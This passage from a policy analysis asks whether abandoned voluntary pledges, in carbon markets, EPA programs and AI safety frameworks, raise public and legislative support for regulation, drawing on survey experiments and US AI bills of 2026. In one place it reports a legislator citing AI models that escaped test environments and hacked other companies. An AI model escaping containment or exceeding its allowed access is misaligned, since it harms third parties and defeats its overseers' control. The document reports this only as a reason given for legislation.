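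Companies also kept using credits to offset emissions. The Payne Institute's *VCM 2023 Update* found that the number used was stable in 2023, though Panizza and colleagues estimate that it was about 60 million a year lower than expected from earlier growth. The price falls in the first three weeks are the best evidence of the investigation's effect, because later figures also reflect other events, including Verra's announcement in November that it would not submit its existing rainforest methods for approval under the new standards.

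### Credits and companies that escaped

The scandal hurt some types of credits less than others. According to S&P Global, credits for planting trees cost about $12.90 at the beginning of 2023 and $12.95 at the end, while credits for protecting existing forests and other natural areas fell from $11.50 to $3.50. Buyers can easily see the difference between planting a forest and promising that one would otherwise have been cut down. In January, Czapp noted that companies were turning to renewable energy credits because the controversy had not tainted them, but the price of these credits fell from about $3 to $1.80 over the year as buyers began to doubt their quality too.

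Investors also distinguished between types of carbon credit. *Do investors care about the rainforest?* (Allen, Behr and colleagues, 2026) is an event study of 3,072 announcements by 781 listed companies that they had used carbon credits. Before 2023, share prices barely reacted. After the Guardian's investigation, they fell significantly when a company used ordinary forest credits, but not when the credits carried an additional certificate for benefits to wildlife and local communities.

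Allen and colleagues see this as evidence that high-quality certification helps protect a company's reputation. But the certificate covers wildlife and communities, whereas the scandal was about exaggerated carbon savings. Projects that earn it may be better run in general, in which case investors were right to trust them more. Or investors may have been reassured by an extra label without checking what it certified, as they may have been with Responsible Care.

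Other companies responded by dropping their own promises. In June 2023 Nestlé withdrew pledges to make some of its brands carbon neutral, and Shell scrapped plans to invest up to $100 million in offsets, according to Mongabay's *Forest carbon credits and the voluntary market* (2024). Nestlé did so amid fears of lawsuits. One organisation's failure can therefore lead others to abandon their pledges, even when no customer or investor blames those others for it.

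These defections may have done some good. Panizza and colleagues found that companies that stopped using credits after the scandal cut emissions from their own operations by about 19% more than companies that continued. Companies that merely bought fewer credits showed no significant difference. Credits had probably let companies look responsible without changing much, so those that gave them up had to find real reductions. But companies already planning to cut emissions may also have been the most willing to stop using credits. An attempt to correct for this produced a larger estimate, nearly 60%, which is hard to believe over two years. Total emissions, including those of suppliers and customers, did not change significantly.

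### When blame spreads and when it stays with the culprit

A firm's failure most clearly damages the firms that resemble it. In Barnett and King's simplest model, a company with a plant in the same branch of the industry as an accident lost about 0.9 percentage points more than other chemical companies did. American car buyers thought less of BMW because of what Volkswagen had done, while tree-planting credits kept their price when other forest credits collapsed. Outsiders have to notice the similarity, but it need not have much to do with the failure.

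Blame also spreads further when outsiders can't check quality. Of the carbon market price differences that Panizza and colleagues could explain, the identities of the developer, certifier and verifier account for about 53%, and the project's features for only 27%. Buyers who rely on who is behind a project have little other evidence of its quality when one of those organizations fails.

Poor information can also lead activists to blame the wrong company. Lenox argues that activists who cannot compare companies may attack the largest or most visible one, or even the one that discloses the most, because it gives them more to criticise. Activists singled out Nike and Starbucks over working conditions that, according to Barnett and King, were no worse than their competitors'. Anthropic runs this risk because its record is the easiest to check.

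One firm's accident does more damage to other firms when the industry has recently had a crisis. Bhopal more than tripled what a firm lost when another company had an accident, even though the later accidents were ordinary ones. Barnett and King cite research by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber suggesting that people treat even a small mishap as a warning if the technology is unfamiliar, whereas a train crash can kill many people without changing how the public views trains. AI is unfamiliar too, but it has had no disaster on the scale of Bhopal. If one happens, people may judge later lapses more harshly, including lapses that would attract little attention today.

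People are more likely to blame only the company at fault when they can tell companies apart and switch to another one. People who objected to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon could install Claude instead, but legislators writing one law for the whole industry can't switch companies. A broken pledge could therefore bring a company's competitors more users while also hurting their standing in Congress.

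## Whether defections raise support for government regulation

People who lose trust in an industry don't necessarily want a law to control it. In the most useful experiments on this question, researchers measured how much a working voluntary program reduces support for regulation. That reduction gives a rough idea of how much support could return if companies abandoned the program.

### How a voluntary program lowers support for strict rules

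Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked people about six strict environmental rules that the US government might adopt, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna, a ban on plastic food and drink containers, and a requirement that every new car get at least 60 miles per gallon. Each question gave arguments for and against the rule. People first said whether the government should adopt the rule, with no mention of voluntary action. They then answered again, this time supposing that companies had voluntarily agreed to do something about the problem.

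The imaginary programs varied in coverage, with either all or half of the industry's companies taking part, and in depth. In the deep version of the tuna program, companies agreed not to fish in 40% of the waters where bluefin live, and in the shallow version 20%. Carmakers promised that every new car would get at least 50 miles per gallon in the deep version and at least 40 in the shallow one. Malhotra and colleagues chose 40 because it was close to the average that the law already required for 2020. Each person then read about a program with the same measures but the other level of coverage, and answered a third time.

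The researchers measured support for the rule on a seven-point scale, then converted the answers to a scale from 0 (strongest opposition) to 100 (strongest support). They surveyed the public, government officials, and members, donors and political email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group.

| Group | People surveyed | Support before any mention of a program | Change if all companies take part | Change if half take part |
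|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2014 | 1,708 | 50 | −10 to −11 | −2 to −3 |
| Government officials, 2015 | 923 | 39 | −9 to −11 | About zero |
| Audubon affiliates, 2013 | 2,374 | 69 | −14 to −20 | −2 to −3 |

If half of the companies took part, the officials' support for government regulation changed by between a two-point fall and a one-point rise, depending on whether the issue was the first, second or third they considered (*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018). The same document covers 1,722 people who had signed an online petition about climate change. Their support fell by 10 to 19 points if all companies took part, and hardly at all if half did.

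A fall of ten points could mean that one person in ten switched from the strongest support to the strongest opposition, or that everyone moved a little more than half a step toward opposition on the seven-point scale. Either would be a large effect for a short paragraph about a program much weaker than the proposed rule.

People who answer the same question three times may guess that the researchers expect them to change their minds. Malhotra and colleagues checked for this in 2018 by repeating the experiment on two of the issues with about 4,000 more people, some of whom answered only once. The effects were about the same.

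The public reacted as strongly to shallow programs as to deep ones, but activists reacted more to deep ones. When all companies took part, a deep program lowered the Audubon group's support for regulation by 20 points and a shallow one by 14. An industry with full participation could therefore get most of the benefit by promising the weaker measures, even among these committed environmentalists.

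The difference between coverage and depth matters for AI because most of the defections on record are rewrites, which weaken a company's promises without reducing the number of companies taking part. If people react to AI pledges as they did to these programs, a company could weaken its promises considerably without adding much to public demand for law, as long as it still seemed to be taking part. The public's reaction to Anthropic's revision may then depend less on what changed than on how people heard about it. Someone who read that the company had dropped its pledge would count one fewer participant, while someone who read that it had updated its policy would not.

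### How much support a departure could give back

The figures in the table imply that most of the lost support for regulation would return if departures cut a program's coverage from all companies to half. Support would recover about 8 of the 10 or 11 points lost among the public, 12 to 17 of the 14 to 20 points lost among the Audubon group, and nearly all of the loss among officials.

The estimate depends on the order in which people read the scenarios, though. Half of each group read about full participation first and 50 percent participation second, which more closely resembles watching a program shrink than the reverse order does. After the second scenario, support for the rules was back at its starting level among Audubon affiliates, 1 point above it among officials, and 2 to 3 points above it among the petitioners. When people read about 50 percent participation first, it lowered support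 by 2 to 3 points among officials and by 3 to 6 points among Audubon affiliates.

Seeing the two scenarios one after the other probably exaggerated the contrast between them. The supplement has results for only the first program each person read about, before they could compare the two. In those results, full participation lowered officials' support by 9 points and half participation lowered it by 4, so if participation fell from full to half, only 5 of the 9 points would return. In the Audubon group, 10 or 11 of the 17 to 19 points would return. These estimates use less of the data and are less precise, but they are a reason to say that a little over half of the lost support would return, and possibly all of it.

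Few industries lose half their participants at once, so a second experiment with officials, in 2016, is more helpful here because it used five levels of coverage. Each of the 608 officials again saw two programs per issue, and a random half saw the broader one first.

| Share of companies taking part | Change in officials' support, broader program first | Change in officials' support, narrower program first |
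|---|---|---|
| 100% | −14 | −13 |
| 95% | −8 | −8 |
| 75% | −6 | −4 |
| 55% | −1 | −1 |
| 50% | −2 | −4 |

The first few absences did the most damage. When 5% of companies stayed out, the program lost 5 or 6 of its 13 or 14 points, roughly as much as it lost when the next 45% stayed out too. The figures don't show why. Officials may see a law as the only way to reach companies that refuse to join, however few there are, or "all companies" may simply be easier to believe in than "95% of companies". The drop also varied by issue, from nine points for cars to one for plastic packaging, so the exact number is not a reliable guide to other industries.

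Twelve companies, including Anthropic, have published AI safety frameworks of the same general kind. If officials had believed that these twelve were the whole industry and that all were keeping their promises, one departure would reduce coverage to 92% and, by interpolation between the rows of the table, about 6 points of support for regulation would return. But many officials probably never believed that coverage was complete, in which case the pledges had not lowered their support by 13 points. Anthropic also still has a framework, so it may not count as having left. Six points is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, at least if officials judge AI companies as they judged fishing fleets and carmakers.

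The officials surveyed also differed from the people who will decide on AI law. About three quarters of the first sample and four fifths of the second worked in local government, for example as council members and mayors. Fewer than one in ten of the officials invited to each survey completed it. In the first sample, the effects did not differ much between local, state and federal officials, but that sample included only about 100 federal officials.

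### Why a departure is different from an absence

Participants in these experiments compared two imagined industries, one in which every company had joined a program and one in which half had never joined. No participant saw a company leave, so the difference in their responses may overstate or understate the effect of defection.

A real departure could raise support for regulation by more than these figures suggest. The companies that stayed out of the hypothetical programs had promised nothing, so nobody had reason to feel deceived by them. In Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game, people forgave bad conduct much more slowly when it broke a promise. The companies that joined the hypothetical programs were also certain to keep their commitments. After a real defection, people may start to doubt the companies that remain, just as Volkswagen's cheating made American car buyers think less of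 BMW. Support for regulation could then rise above its level before the program existed.

When companies abandon their pledges, support for regulation could also rise by less than the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues suggests, or not at all. Participants were told how many companies a program covered and assured that its measures were real. Outside an experiment, few people know how many companies have signed a pledge, and most broken corporate climate targets have gone unreported. The regulations in the experiment were also much stricter than the voluntary programs, and most were outright bans. People may have thought a voluntary program made a ban unnecessary but still wanted a milder law requiring companies to keep their pledges. The experiment didn't include that option, which is probably the most important one for AI.

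### What happened when a magazine called the companies liars

A Swiss experiment comes closer to the case of a pledge exposed as misleading. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults in November and December 2019 about either plastic waste from supermarkets or emissions from imported cars. A control group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another group read a text about the industry's voluntary efforts, based on real company statements. The supermarkets, for instance, promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020. A final group read the same text about voluntary efforts, then what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing. The article on supermarkets argued that the paper they were substituting for plastic was no better for the environment, and that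 claims to be green were often "a bold lie".

Kolcava expected the accusation to raise support for regulation, for reasons he set out in a simple model developed with Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer:

R = R(P(L), M(L)).

People's demand for more regulation rises with the good they expect it to do and falls with the cost they expect of getting companies to do still more. If people think companies are already doing a lot voluntarily, they expect more regulation to achieve less and cost more, because the easy improvements have already been made. An accusation of greenwashing should make people think companies are doing less, so they should expect regulation to do more good at a lower cost and want more of it.

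The first step happened as predicted. Compared with the control group, people who read the accusation rated the companies' voluntary measures as less effective, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less inclined to think that protecting the environment was in the companies' interest, by 0.48 points. These effects are moderate, at about 0.41 and 0.24 standard deviations.

Reading about the accused companies barely changed people's support for regulation. Kolcava asked whether the law should make companies report publicly on their actions, and whether it should drastically reduce the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars. On neither question did people who read about the accused companies differ significantly from the control group. They were 0.16 points more favorable to compulsory reporting than people who had read only about the voluntary efforts. That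 is equivalent to a little under 3 points on the 100-point scale that Malhotra and colleagues used, and it was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance could fairly easily have produced it. The effect on support for direct restrictions was not significant even at that level.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that people who stop believing in self-regulation will automatically call for legislation. But people on the political right, and those who cared less about the environment, did become more supportive of some regulation after the accusation. Reading about the voluntary efforts had slightly reduced support among people on the left and strong environmentalists, and the accusation only brought it back to about where it had been. Many of them already wanted regulation and may already have suspected greenwashing, so their support had little room to rise. These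 comparisons are more tentative than the main results because Kolcava did not assign people's views at random.

In the supermarket version, people who read the accusation also thought consumers had more responsibility for reducing plastic waste, by 0.42 points compared with the control group. Kolcava suggests that some may have decided to avoid the packaging instead of asking the government to act. He notes that the result might differ for industries whose damage consumers can do little to reduce through their purchases. This applies to the catastrophic risks that AI safety pledges address, since people can't protect themselves from a dangerous model by using a different chatbot. A similar accusation against an AI company could therefore produce more demand for regulation than the one against supermarkets did, though no result here tests that.

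In an earlier survey of 1,677 Swiss citizens, *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, Kolcava and Bernauer (2021) found that people who saw business and the state as working well together on environmental policy were more likely to favor self-regulation. This correlation does not show that a scandal which damaged people's view of business would turn them against self-regulation. When Kolcava's experiment damaged a closely related belief, most people's policy preferences did not change. Someone's general outlook may shape both their view of business and their view of regulation, so that changing one has little effect on the other.

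The American and Swiss results seem to conflict, since voluntary action lowered support for regulation by ten points in the United States, but accusations of bad faith hardly raised it in Switzerland. Part of the explanation may be that voluntary efforts had lowered support less in Switzerland. Among Swiss respondents asked about cars, those who read about the industry's efforts were only about 0.03 points less favorable to compulsory reporting than the control group. Malhotra and colleagues told people to assume that every company was taking a specific step, whereas Kolcava told them what companies claimed and promised, and they could decide whether to believe it. A defection can restore support for regulation only if the pledge had lowered it, and a pledge that few people believed probably had not lowered it.

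Kolcava concludes that if the public doesn't punish shallow promises, an industry's easiest strategy is to get every company to promise a little, and a company gains nothing politically by promising more. Both experiments support this, but in the American one, activists did care about depth, and they are the people who organize petitions and lobby legislators. Kolcava thinks organized campaigns are a more reliable check on companies than shifts in public opinion. The Audubon group lost the most enthusiasm for regulation when all companies joined a program, so an industry whose program broke up might face renewed pressure from activists long before national polls showed any change.

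### Who people want to write the rules for AI

Researchers have tested what people want from AI governance more thoroughly than how a broken pledge would change those preferences. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, two months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between pairs of proposals with randomly varied features, to estimate how much each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

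Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, and applied either nationally or internationally. They also differed in whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which is the feature relevant to self-regulation.

People chose proposals designed for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals designed for innovation. They chose proposals written by government only about 3 points more often than those written by technology firms. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. For AI in the workplace, the combined results showed no clear preference between government and firms. Even the less popular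 options scored above the middle of the scale when people rated each proposal separately.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people generally prefer public rules to self-regulation and that a strategy relying on the industry could meet resistance. Their results support a weaker version of this, because the preference was only three points and varied with the order of the questions. It was 3 to 4 points stronger when people considered an area of AI second or third than when they considered it first, a difference about as large as the preference itself. The wording may also have blurred the choice, since a proposal in which technology firms develop regulation could mean either voluntary pledges or binding rules that companies help to draft. Preferences were slightly clearer among the 61% of respondents who passed an attention check, so inattention may have hidden some of the difference.

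The preference for safety is so much larger that, since the effects of the features roughly add up, people would on average choose a safety proposal written by technology firms over an innovation proposal written by a government, by about 9 points. They seem to care more about what the rules are for than about who writes them, so many may accept self-regulation as long as they think it protects them. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pause, and people could take that as a sign that self-regulation will put competition ahead of safety when the two conflict. If so, the reason for a defection could do more damage than the defection itself. This is speculation, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not mention any company's pledges to their respondents.

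Their survey also gives some support to Kolcava's finding that views of companies and views of regulation can change independently. People who trusted technology firms were about as likely as others to agree that AI requires regulation. They also slightly preferred that the government write it, though less strongly than others did. If trust in companies has so little to do with support for regulation, a broken pledge could lower trust without raising that support. But like the Swiss survey of 1,677 people, this one compared different people at one time, so it can't show how the same people's support for regulation would change if they lost trust.

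People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, including one that asked them to identify Anthropic as an AI company, had a stronger preference than others for government to write the rules. So did people with a high income, a university-level education and a professional or managerial job, whose preference for government over the firms was about 9 points stronger than that of people with none of these. Such people are probably more likely to hear about a change in a company's safety policy. But they already lean toward government, and as with the Swiss left, the news may not surprise them much.

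### American polls before and after the revision

American opinion has moved toward regulation since Anthropic's revision. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from October by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more. So did 57% of people who said they love AI, which is hard to attribute to hostility toward AI companies.

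Navigator Research's two surveys don't show whether abandoned pledges contributed to the six-point rise in support. The best-known pledge was abandoned between the surveys, but they were ten months apart, and the rise could have happened at any time in between. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be about four points, so the rise is probably real but could be as small as two points or as large as ten.

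Other events also took place in those months, including Anthropic's public fight with the Pentagon, and trust in AI brands had already begun to fall. When Navigator Research asked people to choose their two main concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, which included cyberattacks and scams as well as threats to humanity. The economy and effects on society, such as fake content and students who fail to learn, were each chosen by 35%. A person with any of these concerns could want more regulation without having heard of a safety pledge.

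Navigator Research also asked people to name the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, and then to 16% in September and 21% in October. Most of the increase came too late for Anthropic's revision to be an obvious cause. Support for regulation may have changed differently, but nothing in the two surveys suggests that it jumped in the spring.

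Pew's survey on confidence in AI companies ended the day before the revision, so it would have been a better baseline. If Pew had repeated it in March, any change would have been much easier to interpret than one over ten months, though it would still have included the effect of the Pentagon dispute.

### How little trust there was to lose

Even a perfectly timed poll might have missed a loss of trust, because only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology in YouGov's survey before the revision. Suppose that a third of those who trusted the companies would stop if they heard about an abandoned pledge. If everyone heard, trust would fall from 15% to 10%, which a large poll could detect. But the revision was probably even less well known than the Pentagon dispute, which 12% had heard a lot about. If 12% heard about the revision, and they were typical of the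 rest, trust would fall by 0.6 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.6 points for a poll of 2,000 people.

Support for regulation also has a ceiling, but how close it is depends on the question. When Navigator Research asked about "more regulation" in general, a third of Americans could still be persuaded in principle. More specific proposals leave much less room. Independent review of powerful systems already had 89% support in Verasight's poll, and independent safety standards had 86% in Quinnipiac's, so a scandal could add at most 11 and 14 points, respectively. The people who still disagree are probably the hardest to persuade. Kolcava thought support for restricting disposable plastics had reached a similar ceiling.

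Those limits make the small changes in the polls hard to interpret. The public may not care about broken pledges, or it may have given up on pledges before companies broke them. The very low trust in technology executives that pollsters found in August 2023 favors the second explanation. If that explanation is right, AI pledges never lowered public demand for government regulation by much, as full participation by companies did in the American experiment, and so abandoning the pledges could not raise it by much.

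Navigator Research also asked respondents which three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside the government and the industry were chosen by 48%, and a new federal agency by 33%. AI companies and an international organization each got 21%, and 17% of respondents trusted none of the options. Because respondents could choose three, some of those who chose AI companies probably wanted another body to oversee the companies too. A defection might therefore increase demand for outside checks on the companies' promises at least as much as demand for laws to replace those promises.

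Whether public opinion leads to legislation may depend on how much people care about regulation as well as on whether they support it. A majority already wanted more regulation in December 2025, when only 7% thought AI was one of the five issues Washington should focus on, so legislators could ignore that majority at little risk. By the following October, the majority was only slightly larger, but three times as many people considered AI a priority, about the same share as for crime or taxes. A broken pledge could make a law more likely without changing anyone's mind about regulation if it gave people who already wanted a law a reason to insist on one. Neither Malhotra and colleagues nor Kolcava measured how strongly respondents would press for the rules they supported, so their experiments could have missed this effect.

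## What governments did after voluntary programs failed

Official decisions are stronger evidence than survey answers of how much a failed program harms an industry, but they are harder to interpret because officials usually have several reasons for a decision and may not publish the most important one.

### What companies get for taking part

A company that abandons a voluntary program can lose only the benefits it gained by joining. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began inviting companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Of the 10,167 companies it invited to this program, called 33/50, 1,294 accepted. The targets were not legally enforceable, and companies were "free to renege", according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. The EPA called participation "enforcement neutral",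 meaning that it would neither spare members ordinary inspections nor give other companies extra scrutiny.

Members seem to have got relief anyway. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 1,257 plants belonging to 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995. In an average year before the program took effect, regulators inspected 32% of members' plants and 25% of other companies' plants. Afterward they inspected 30% and 28%. After adjusting for differences such as company size, location and how much each plant polluted, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 membership had cut a plant's annual chance of being inspected by 26% and of facing an enforcement action by 44%. Companies that regulators had recently acted against were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, so some probably expected the relief.

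Regulators may have had good reason to go easier on members. Innes and Sam estimate that the program cut members' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, though they cite other researchers who found that the effect vanished after accounting for general trends. But 70 to 85% of that reduction came in the first year, while the relief from inspections was largest in 1995. A company could apparently keep receiving fewer inspections long after it had made most of its cuts. Innes and Sam did not compare members that met their targets with members that missed them, so their results can't show whether regulators increased inspections again when a company broke its pledge.

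The German government offered industry a larger reward. In March 1995, shortly before Berlin hosted a UN climate conference, industry associations declared that they would cut their energy use or carbon emissions per unit of output by up to 20% by 2005. In return, the government shelved an energy tax and a planned regulation on waste heat. A year later the associations dropped the words "up to" and accepted monitoring by an outside economic research institute.

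A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens won the 1998 election after campaigning for the tax, and introduced it in April 1999 even though industry had not abandoned its declaration to the previous government. Manufacturers initially paid only a fifth of the standard rate. The declaration may have helped them get this discount and a four-year delay.

### The program that closed and the one that survived

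The EPA's Performance Track program gave companies with good environmental records fewer inspections and lighter rules if they pledged to do more. It began in June 2000, according to EPA's *Notice To Terminate the National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2009), and eventually covered more than 500 facilities. A Philadelphia Inquirer investigation published in December 2008 found that the program had praised companies with suspect records, spent millions on recruiting and publicity, and failed to check members' pledges independently, according to the newspaper's *EPA will cancel Performance Track* (2009).

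Lisa Jackson, who had run New Jersey's environmental agency, that month called the EPA's Performance Track "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value", as quoted in The Inquirer's *EPA Performance Track Program* (2009). By March 2009 she was head of the EPA, and she halted the program. The agency formally ended it in May, five months after the investigation.

Jackson gave a much gentler official explanation in a memo to members, EPA's *Next Steps for the National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2009). She wrote that the program came from "a different era" and that members of Congress had asked the agency to pause it. She thanked the companies and mentioned no failure by any of them. The memo leaves out the connection with the investigation, but readers who relied only on the newspaper might exaggerate that connection, because a new president had taken office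 in January and his predecessor's EPA had promoted Performance Track for eight years. The EPA didn't replace the program with stricter rules. Members lost their privileges and were again regulated like everyone else.

Jackson still supported some voluntary programs. Her priorities for 2010 included expanding on the success of Energy Star, a label for energy-efficient products, according to ISHN's *EPA administrator names agency priorities for 2010* (2010). In March 2010, congressional auditors reported that they had submitted 20 fake products and obtained Energy Star approval for 15, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. The government kept the label but, from 2011, required independent laboratories to test products and independent certifiers to approve them.

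Officials may have found Energy Star easier to rescue because a laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses. Performance Track certified that a company was an environmental leader, which is much harder to test. AI pledges include both kinds of promise. An outsider can more easily check whether a company published a report on time than whether its safeguards are adequate.

### European rules after Volkswagen and greenwashing

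The Volkswagen case shows how slowly governments can act even on a proven deception. It can't show how they react when a company breaks only a promise, because Volkswagen also broke the law. When regulators exposed the cheating in September 2015, the European Commission was already reviewing the existing system, in which national authorities approved cars based largely on tests that carmakers paid for. In January 2016 the Commission proposed new approval rules and said the Volkswagen revelations were the reason they went further than it had planned. The European Union adopted the new regulation in May 2018 and applied it from September 2020, five years after the exposure. The Commission can now check cars already on the road, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

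European governments also protected their carmakers. In October 2015, less than six weeks after the scandal broke, they agreed that new diesel models could emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides in road tests due to start in 2017. Adding road tests was better than relying only on laboratory tests, but the allowance made them much easier to pass.

In February 2024, the European Union adopted a directive that regulates companies' environmental claims but doesn't require them to promise anything. Under the directive, which took effect in September 2026, a company can't advertise a future environmental achievement unless it has published a detailed and realistic plan, which an independent expert must regularly check. It also can't call a product carbon neutral based on offsets.

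The Commission said it proposed the directive because of a pattern of misleading claims, not any particular defection. In its 2020 study, it had judged 53% of the environmental claims it examined vague, misleading or unfounded. The Guardian's investigation of rainforest credits came after the Commission proposed the directive in March 2022, but it may have helped persuade the European Parliament to add the ban on offset claims in 2023. A companion law would have required companies to have their claims verified before using them, but in June 2025, after conservative members of the Parliament objected to the burden on business, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

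A directive of this kind for AI might have forced Anthropic to explain in 2023 how it would keep its promise to pause, though it would not have stopped the company from dropping that promise. Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic had no plausible explanation for the higher security levels.

### Whether legislators have cited abandoned AI pledges

Legislators have pressed AI companies to account for specific pledges at least twice. In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking whether the company would honor its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI had recently disbanded the team that was supposed to use it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its flagship model weeks before the model's safety report. Neither letter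 led to a law.

The American legislators behind the main AI bills of 2026 have given reasons other than broken pledges. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, came closest to citing them in November. "No industry gets to police itself," she said in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She wanted a law under which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise". But her example was AI models that had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, not a promise that a company had broken. Her cosponsor Don Beyer also pointed to recent incidents, along with experts' warnings.

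Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that "unenforceable voluntary commitments and self-regulation will not cut it". He cited Congress's failure to regulate social media and foreign interference online as evidence. He also argued that a law must bind "all companies, not simply those who agree to do so". Similarly, officials in the American experiment regained most of their interest in regulation when some companies stayed out of a program.

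Advocacy groups have not emphasized abandoned pledges either. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition accused AI companies of breaking the public's trust "time and again" by releasing dangerous products. It called the companies' recent voluntary commitments to transparency a step forward, but said the companies decided how far those commitments went. It also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their safety commitments, but it named no pledge that a company had dropped.

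The sponsors of these bills were arguing that companies can't be left to set their own rules, and Anthropic's revision would have been a convenient example. They didn't use it, which is fairly good evidence that it mattered little to them or that they expected voters not to have heard of it. The revision could still have had an indirect effect, because legislative staff and the experts who advise them had probably read about it and may have lost some trust in voluntary pledges as a result, even if they never cited it.

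### Three bills and Anthropic's own proposal

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who evaluates the models | Main requirement |
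|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet standards set by the government |

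The SAFE AI Act comes closest to replacing the promise that Anthropic dropped. It would let regulators make companies limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified amount of human oversight. A limit on every American company would ease the competitive pressure that Anthropic blamed for its revision, though foreign competitors could still advance. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

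The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with four other members from both parties, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reported. According to Policy Gradients, that version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's December version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Supporters quoted in *What They're Saying*, published by Trahan's office, praised the July bill for its audits and emergency powers. One pointed to recent incidents of models misbehaving, and another thought the sponsors had been "watching the same news as the rest of us".

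Anthropic asked for binding rules in June, less than four months after dropping its promise to pause. Quartz reported that the company wanted Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay any that posed a catastrophic risk. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

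Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which governments regulate because they can kill many people. His proposal is also consistent with the company's reasons for the February revision, since a law would bind the competitors that Anthropic said it couldn't risk falling behind. Abandoning a pledge can therefore lead to demand for law even if it angers no one, because the company that found its promise too hard to keep alone wants everyone else to share the burden. Mowshowitz might answer that Anthropic could have asked for the law first and kept its promise until it passed.

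### Whether such rules favor the leading companies

A company that asks for regulation may be hoping to burden its competitors. Innes and Sam describe a version of this theory in which a company that can meet a strict standard cheaply adopts it voluntarily, so that the government will impose it on competitors for whom it is expensive. Their results give the theory little support. Companies in more concentrated industries, where the strategy should be most profitable, were not significantly more likely to join the 33/50 program. Companies that spent more on research were slightly more likely to join, but that may be because they could reduce pollution more cheaply.

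Even Schiff, who wants strict AI rules, warned against using them to "lock in monopolies". The industry group NetChoice objected that audits under the draft that became the FRONTIER Act could expose companies' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under that draft, a company would pay $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.002% for one earning $50 billion. The fine would therefore hardly affect the largest companies. Anthropic's proposal to tie fines to revenue would be fairer to smaller companies, whatever Anthropic's motives.

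Thresholds for size and computing also weaken the objection. A small startup would have no obligations under Anthropic's proposal, and supporters of the FRONTIER Act praised it for focusing on a handful of leading companies. The burden would fall on a company just large enough to compete with the leaders, which would have to pay for audits and security that the leaders already have. Governments can also choose thresholds badly. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, criticize earlier rules in Europe and the United States for relying on computing power instead of actual risk. They still want a law, and think it was somewhere between naive and arrogant to expect the industry to regulate itself alone.

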